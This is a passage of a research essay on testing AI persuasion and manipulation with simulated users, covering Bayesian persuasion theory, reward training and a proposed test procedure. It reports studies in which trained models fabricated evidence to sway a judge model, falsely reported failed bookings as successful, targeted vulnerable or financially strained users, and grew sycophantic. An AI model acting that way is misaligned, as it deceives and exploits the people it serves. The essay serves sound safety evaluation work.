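The three models trained only on Grether's rule came closer to Bayes' rule, which is a special case of Grether's. The Mistral model's error on Bayes' rule fell from 30 to 7.5 points. But all three models got worse at motivated updating, in which the user resists some evidence more than other evidence.

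These errors measure distance from a formula, not from human behaviour. To compare models with people, Cheng and colleagues estimated the two parameters of Grether's rule and a threshold for convicting from the verdicts in each of 446 court sessions. For ten sessions, they then tested whether models matched the real verdicts better when the prompt gave these numbers or when it described a judge with similar biases.

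| Model | Verdicts matched with the formula | Verdicts matched with a description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.2% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.6% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.8% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 57.0% |

The formula helped most of the stronger models, but it seems to have had an advantage because its parameters came from verdicts in the same sessions. A verdict also shows only whether a belief was above or below a threshold, so it is weak evidence of how anyone updated. The comparison covers only prompting, so it can't show whether the training made receivers more like people.

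Telling a model to follow Bayes' rule can fall far short of making it an informed Bayesian. Cheng and colleagues trained a Mistral model as a prosecutor against GPT-5-mini, which was told to follow Bayes' rule and started from a 50% belief in guilt. In the test games with this kind of receiver, probably about twenty, the prosecutor raised that belief by an average of 0.500, the largest rise possible, so GPT-5-mini became practically certain of guilt every time. By the limit in the second section, an informed Bayesian who starts at 50% should expect to become that certain in at most half of all cases. Such certainty in every game could be justified only if every defendant happened to be guilty.

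### A prosecutor trained on a trusting judge

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models as prosecutors on 1,121 Old Bailey trials and tested them on 100 others. The prosecutor had a list of the real evidence and three rounds to argue. The judge was a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, instructed to update by Bayes' rule. The prosecutor was rewarded for how much the judge's belief in guilt rose, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

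A "neutral" judge's belief started at 50% and a "stubborn" judge's at 10%. With the stubborn judge, 100 steps of training increased the average rise in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor, Qwen3-4B, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B. Although the prosecutor's prompt included an instruction to be honest, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. After training, the smaller prosecutor fabricated something in 73% of games with the neutral judge and in nearly all games with the stubborn one.

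In one trial, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor first argued mainly from the real evidence, and the judge's probability of guilt rose from 10% to 45%, with the judge noting that there was no eyewitness or confession. In the next round, the prosecutor cited a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and the video could not have existed, because the trials in the collection end in 1913.

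After the training, the models also invented more claims in other settings, where they played a seller describing a house or a nutritionist advising a patient.

### Why an informed judge would not reward fabrication

The judge's prompt warned that the prosecutor wanted a conviction and might reveal only part of the evidence, but said that the evidence he did reveal "is always true". The judge couldn't check this because it saw a summary of the case but not the list of evidence. In the terms of Lizzeri and colleagues' experiment, the judge was told that the prosecutor could only tell the truth or stay silent, when he could in fact say anything.

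A language model that calculated perfectly with this prompt would be a naive Bayesian user. Suppose that real confessions exist for 30% of guilty defendants and 1% of innocent ones. A naive judge, who believes every reported confession is real, will raise her probability of guilt from 10% to 77% when she hears of one. If the prosecutor invents a confession in half of the cases that lack one, she will hear of a confession for 65% of guilty defendants and 50.5% of innocent ones. A judge who knows how often he does this will raise her probability only to 12.5%. If he invents one in every case that lacks one, and she knows it, she will stay at 10%.

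Knowing the prosecutor's habits would be enough only if the judge kept that knowledge up to date. If she correctly expected honesty at the start of training, the prosecutor could gain by starting to lie, and would keep gaining until she noticed. The judge in the experiment couldn't detect this change, because its instructions and weights stayed fixed while the prosecutor learned.

With the evidence list, she could recognize a false claim even if the prosecutor had only just started lying. An invented confession would give her no reason to think the defendant guilty, and might make her suspect that the real case was weak. If she also had a correct model of the prosecutor, she would know how to interpret the lie. Training would then not reward more fabrications.

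The experiment contains good evidence that the missing list mattered. Wei and colleagues also used the same Qwen model to audit the prosecutors' arguments for misconduct, giving it the evidence list and telling it to look for false claims. People reviewed its decisions about all kinds of misconduct in 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. The model could therefore identify many of the invented claims that helped persuade it as a judge, although as an auditor it had also been told to look for them.

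False trust does not explain everything, because the judge also seems to have updated incorrectly. The trained prosecutors told it what to believe, for instance that the probability of guilt was now over 90%, and misstated the burden of proof. A Bayesian should ignore such statements because they are not evidence. Yet in 8,800 games, telling the judge what to believe was among the tactics most strongly associated with a larger rise in its belief, along with misrepresenting and inventing evidence. This is only a correlation. The judge's instructions were not consistently Bayesian either. A judge who is stubborn only because she starts at 10% can still be Bayesian, but the prompt also told this one to update "reluctantly". It also had to report its belief without reasoning aloud first.

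After the prosecutor was trained, the stubborn judge's average belief in guilt was about 96%, whereas an informed Bayesian who starts at 10% expects her average belief to stay at 10%. If most of the defendants were guilty, the prior was wrong and true evidence could justify part of the rise. But before training, the prosecutor had raised the judge's average belief to only 59% on the same trials with the same evidence.

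None of this undermines Wei and colleagues' main finding that rewarding persuasion alone can teach a model to fabricate when its listener can't tell. They took the Bayesian instruction from the earlier Old Bailey games and say their analysis doesn't depend on the judge being Bayesian. However, they don't show that a model would learn to fabricate if its listener were an informed Bayesian user.

Their attempts to fix the problem also suggest that the reward causes it. After training, the prosecutor could recognize fabrications almost perfectly, but it used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each forbidden tactic the auditor found cut the number used by more than half, but the prosecutor then became much less persuasive than it had without the penalty. The penalty partly made up for the judge's ignorance, because the auditor had the list.

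Letting the judge check whether each item the prosecutor cites is on the record would be better than giving the judge the whole list. With the whole list, the prosecutor would have no facts left to reveal, so the game would no longer test how he selects them. Researchers could then repeat the training with a judge who can check the record, a judge who is only warned that the prosecutor may lie, and the original judge. Comparing the three would show how much of the fabrication came from the sentence promising that the prosecutor's evidence was true.

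## What does each model of the user hide about the risk of manipulation?

Training prosecutors against different judges is informative because each judge rewards different tactics. A system in training repeats the tactics that have earned it reward, and a tactic earns nothing if the simulated user can't respond to it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the system's score, revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system behaves that way. A test that finds no manipulation shows only that the system did not pursue the incentive. If the incentive was absent because of how the developer wrote the simulated user, more training won't reveal it.

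### Why wording earns nothing from an informed Bayesian

An informed Bayesian learns nothing from repeats that she recognizes, or from wording that doesn't depend on the facts, such as when a doctor tosses a coin to choose his words. She takes the same action whichever wording she reads, so the chatbot's expected reward is also the same. Training strengthens choices that get more reward than their alternatives, so even after a million runs, any preference for one wording over another will be due to chance.

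A developer who finds no alarming language after such training has therefore learned nothing about whether it would work on people. The training also doesn't penalize alarming language, so a chatbot that started out using it may keep using it.

Wording can still change for a harmless reason, because wording that varies with the facts is evidence about them. A developer who sees the wording change should check whether it varies with the facts.

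### A sender whose rule keeps changing

An informed user knows the sender's rule, but each training update changes that rule. If the user doesn't learn the new rule, she becomes a naive Bayesian, as the judge did in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

Keeping the judge up to date on the prosecutor's strategy is not enough to reproduce commitment. Suppose the prosecutor accuses 40% of innocent defendants, and the judge knows this and convicts everyone he accuses. Standard training scores each message by how she responds to it now. Each additional accusation leads to another conviction, so training pushes up the share of innocent defendants he accuses. These scores don't reflect that more accusations will make each one less convincing. Once the share passes 3/7 and the judge notices, she stops convicting anyone, whatever the prosecutor says.

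To give the system the incentives of a committed sender, the developer has to score whole rules instead of single messages. She changes the rule slightly, lets the user work out what each message now means, and then measures the average reward. Training this way can approach the 60% that Kamenica and Gentzkow calculated.

If the judge is slow to notice changes, the prosecutor can win convictions in more than 60% of cases. He might use his best rule for a year, then accuse everyone for another year before she notices. He gets convictions in 60% of cases in the first year and 100% in the second, or 80% overall. People who use a chatbot are in a similar position to the judge after each new release. A simulated user who always knows the current rule hides this risk.

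Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study a sender who can't commit and a user who learns from experience what his messages mean. Whether he can exploit her depends on how she learns. In a simplified version of their example, a stock rises or falls each day with equal probability, and a broker sends a red or green signal. The user has three choices:

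| | Stock rises | Stock falls |
|---|---|---|
| User buys | She gains 1 | She loses 1 |
| User bets on a fall | She loses 1 | She gains 0.01 |
| User stays out | She gets 0, broker gains 2 | She gets 0, broker loses 2 |

The broker gets nothing if the user buys or bets on a fall. An informed user buys whenever a rise is more likely than a fall, so she never stays out when that would let the broker profit.

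Suppose the user picks whichever action has the best total record for the signal she sees. For 200 days, red means a fall and green means a rise. Then the broker swaps the colours for another 200 days. On red days, two losses wipe out her small gains from betting on a fall, but buying still has a terrible record, so she stays out while the stock rises. On green days she keeps buying, which costs the broker nothing. He earns about 0.5 a day over the whole period.

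She could have protected herself by also reviewing the days when she took each action. On the red days when she stayed out, buying would have earned her 1 almost every time. Lin and Chen prove that a user who learns to avoid this kind of regret keeps the sender's payoff close to what he would get against an informed user, even if he knows her learning method and changes his rule every round.

The limit of p / t can therefore hold again as a long-run average, only if the user finds out how her choices turned out. Someone who asks a chatbot about a conspiracy theory may never find out. Even a sender with a fixed rule has to consider how well people can learn it. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the user estimates the rule from samples, and the results favour rules with few different messages.

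### What a boundedly rational user hides

A simulation with a boundedly rational user can reveal only the weaknesses that its developer wrote into it. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes an earlier simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple recommender learned to tamper with users' political preferences. This strategy worked only because the simulated users were programmed to become more polarized when they saw opposing views. Sparr designed his own recommenders' rewards to encourage manipulation, and he doesn't claim to show that such manipulation happens or is even possible yet.

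When a language model plays the user, the choice of model determines the user's weaknesses, even though nobody specifies them. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation over many turns, uses a language model in place of a human user to avoid harming real people. These simulated users differ from people in ways relevant to manipulation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators and found that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback. More capable models were not necessarily more realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites findings that these simulators are also more predictable and cooperative than people.

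When the simulated user is biased, harm can also look like her own fault. The chatbot described earlier always flatters but reports only true headlines. The table shows how likely a user who trusts it is to ever become 99% sure that a safe vaccine is dangerous.

| How she weighs each headline | Impartial chatbot | Factual flatterer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0% | 0% |
| Gives it half the proper weight | under 0.1% | 8% |
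| Follows Bayes' rule | 0.8% | 15% |
| Gives it double the proper weight | 9% | 22% |

Replacing the flatterer with an impartial chatbot would reduce the risk from 22% to 9%, while having the user weigh the headlines correctly would reduce it only to 15%. A developer needs both comparisons to see that the chatbot's selection of headlines matters more here than how the user weighs them. A developer who simulated only the flatterer and the overreacting user might blame the 22% on the user's overreaction.

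This supports Chandra and colleagues' recommendation not to treat delusional spiralling as a symptom of lazy or irrational thinking, at least for users who don't know how the chatbot selects its answers.

### Is a Bayesian the most robust user possible?

Chandra and colleagues say that their ideal Bayesians provide a "theoretical upper bound on the robustness we can expect from humans". If this were true in general, a developer could test a system on a Bayesian user and assume that people would be no more robust.

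Two users in the table are counterexamples. No message can mislead the user who never updates, but she also never learns anything. The user who gives each headline half its proper weight learns, and is about half as likely to spiral as the Bayesian who trusts the same chatbot. Because her beliefs move more slowly, she is less likely to drift by chance past the point where the flattery becomes self-reinforcing.

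An informed Bayesian is much safer than either of the trusting users who update on the headlines. But she still has up to a 1% chance of becoming 99% sure of the falsehood, while the user who ignores everything has no chance of this.

The claim is true if four conditions hold:

1. The user knows how the sender selects messages.
2. Her prior is accurate.
3. The sender uses the same rule whatever kind of user he faces.
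4. We measure robustness by expected utility instead of counting one kind of error.

For each message, the informed Bayesian takes the action with the highest expected utility given what the message really implies, so nobody with the same preferences can do better on average by responding to the same messages differently. The user who ignores all evidence about the vaccine always declines and gets 0. An informed user who learns the truth before deciding averages 5, because half the time she gets a safe vaccination worth 10.

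The third condition is easy to overlook. A judge who moved only halfway to the correct posterior reached the right verdict more often than a Bayesian judge did when the prosecutor adapted to her, because he had to give her better evidence. A system in training also adapts to its user, so the condition usually fails in the tests researchers want to run.

The simulations by Chandra and colleagues therefore don't show that real people must be at least as vulnerable as the simulated ones.

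### Changing what the user wants

All of these users have fixed preferences. This hides any influence that works by changing what a person wants.

A chatbot could get the woman deciding about the vaccine to accept by raising her belief that it is safe from 50% to 7/12. It could also leave that belief unchanged and persuade her to mind the danger less. If she then values a dangerous vaccination at −10 instead of −14, she is indifferent at 50%, and with the usual tie-breaking assumption she accepts every time. A committed sender who could change only her beliefs could get her to accept at most 6/7 of the time.

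The truth test detects no problem because her belief hasn't changed. She loses 2 on average by her original preferences and breaks even by her new ones. The chatbot could never discover this method in a simulation with fixed preferences.

In their 2024 paper on influenceable reward functions, Carroll and colleagues describe a person by a "cognitive state" that includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, any of which can affect how she rates the system's actions. They count a change in this state as the system's influence only if it differs from what would have happened had the system done nothing.

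This makes preference change visible, but the developer still has to decide which of Bob's preferences count. If the system maximizes the ratings Bob would give at the end, the optimal policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even if the interaction lasts only one step. Using his starting preferences avoids this, but if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the optimal policy is to keep him one and draw him back in if he changes his mind.

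Serving a person's starting preferences can also lead to a change that they come to regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate living as one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious objectives allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing. They also point out that the same numbers can describe good or bad influence, depending on the situation they represent. A simulation can therefore show that a system changes preferences, but not whether the change is objectionable.

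The length of the test also affects which kinds of manipulation appear. Converting Bob benefits the system only over more than two steps, so a test of two steps or fewer would miss it. Clickbait, by contrast, benefits the system immediately but reduces the user's trust later, so a system trained over a longer period may avoid it.

Training a system only on immediate reward doesn't reliably remove long-term incentives. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. Defecting gives the agent more reward immediately, but cooperating gives it more over time. Agents trained only on immediate reward should defect, but some learned to cooperate when the researchers added an outer loop that repeatedly copied the most successful of several agents.

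### How an average user hides targeting

Giving a simulated user the average person's reactions to make her realistic can hide harm to a minority. Suppose a harmful answer earns 1 from the 2% of users who like it and −1 from everyone else. The average user would give it 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so the system would learn to avoid it. But if the system can tell users apart, it earns the most by giving the harmful answer to the 2% and a good one to the others.

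Williams and colleagues found this kind of targeting in 2024 because their simulation included both therapy users who were susceptible and others who were not. The background descriptions hinted that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and made the others seem independent. The chatbot learned to use these cues.

Their other settings relied on different weaknesses. In one, a chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. This requires only misplaced trust, not bias, so it could also work on a naive Bayesian. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

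Later evidence from real systems points in the same direction. After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such harm.

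A system may also target vulnerable people without any training on their feedback. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 language models a hidden sales goal. In one case, an airline customer was choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher and mentioned that money was tight. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the sales goal, but with it, the model used her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

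To separate targeting from ordinary salesmanship, Jiang and colleagues paired each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. They then calculated

targeting = (E_goal − E_none)_vulnerable − (E_goal − E_none)_control

where E is the share of replies that use the customer's situation to push the product. For the nine open-source models, this came to 10.4 percentage points for financial strain and 6.7 for distress. It was −3.4 for customers who said they didn't understand the subject, so the models did not exploit every weakness. One of the 15 models, GPT-6.1-sol, hardly pushed the goal at all.

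### What a null result shows

In the table, a null result means that the system did not learn to manipulate the simulated user. We assume that the system had enough training to learn manipulation if it increased the system's reward, and that only the listed feature of the user varies.

| Simulated user | Influence that can appear | Influence that cannot appear | What a null result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
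| Informed Bayesian | Selective information, within Bayes plausibility | Framing, recognized repeats, abuse of false trust | The system found no gain from selecting information for someone who expects it |
| Naive Bayesian | Flattery, cherry-picking, fabrication, disguised copies | Framing, recognized repeats | It did not exploit this particular mistake about the sender |
| One who adopts the best-fitting model | New interpretations of known facts | Interpretations that the simulation doesn't let her consider | It found no useful story among those allowed |
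| Biased updater | Tactics that suit the bias, such as evidence in steps | Tactics that need a different bias | It did not exploit this bias at this strength |
| Frame-sensitive user | Choosing between descriptions of the same facts | Frames to which the developer gave no effect | It did not exploit the frames included |
| User with changing preferences | Changing what she wants | Changes that the simulation's rule excludes | It found no gain from such changes within the length of the test |

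No row covers all the others. A developer can't solve this by testing only on the most gullible user, because De Clippel and Zhang show that biases have no general ranking.

### A test procedure

The table suggests building the test up from the informed Bayesian and relaxing one assumption at a time.

1. Check the simulator with an informed Bayesian user. Her beliefs should average to her prior, and the system should not exceed p / t. If it does, she is not informed or the program contains an error. With a language model as the sender, the developer can supply both versions of the facts and estimate how often each leads to the same message.

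2. Replace one assumption at a time, keeping the facts and the starting beliefs the same. For example, give the user a false model of the sender but leave her arithmetic and preferences alone. Compare each result with what happens without the system and with an impartial one.

3. Before trusting a null result, write a simple sender that uses the tactic deliberately. If it has no effect, the simulated user can't reveal the risk. If it works, check that the training method can discover it in a very small environment. Krueger and colleagues designed their unit tests for this purpose, because a system may fail to pursue an incentive through lack of capacity, lack of training or bad luck.

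4. Mix different users together and let the system see cues about who they are. Then test it on matched pairs, as Jiang and colleagues did. Sampling at random is inefficient. If only 2% of users are susceptible, 150 random conversations still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. Checking demographic groups separately also matters, since *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites findings that simulators obscure differences between them.

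5. Try every trained system on the users it did not train with. A system that learned to cherry-pick for a naive Bayesian may also mislead a frame-sensitive user. Vary the length of the conversations too, because some influence pays only after several steps.

6. At the end, give the user the correct probabilities and let her choose again. If she returns to her original choice, the system had probably changed her beliefs. If she doesn't, it may have changed what she wants. Score the outcome by both her old and her new preferences, and report any disagreement.

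7. Use experiments with people to estimate how large the effects are, keeping the stakes low. Language models are only a partial substitute. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, their predictions of how far people's beliefs would move had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual changes, and some models consistently predicted too much or too little. Counting manipulative tactics in the conversations was no better, because the counts did not correlate with the size of the change.
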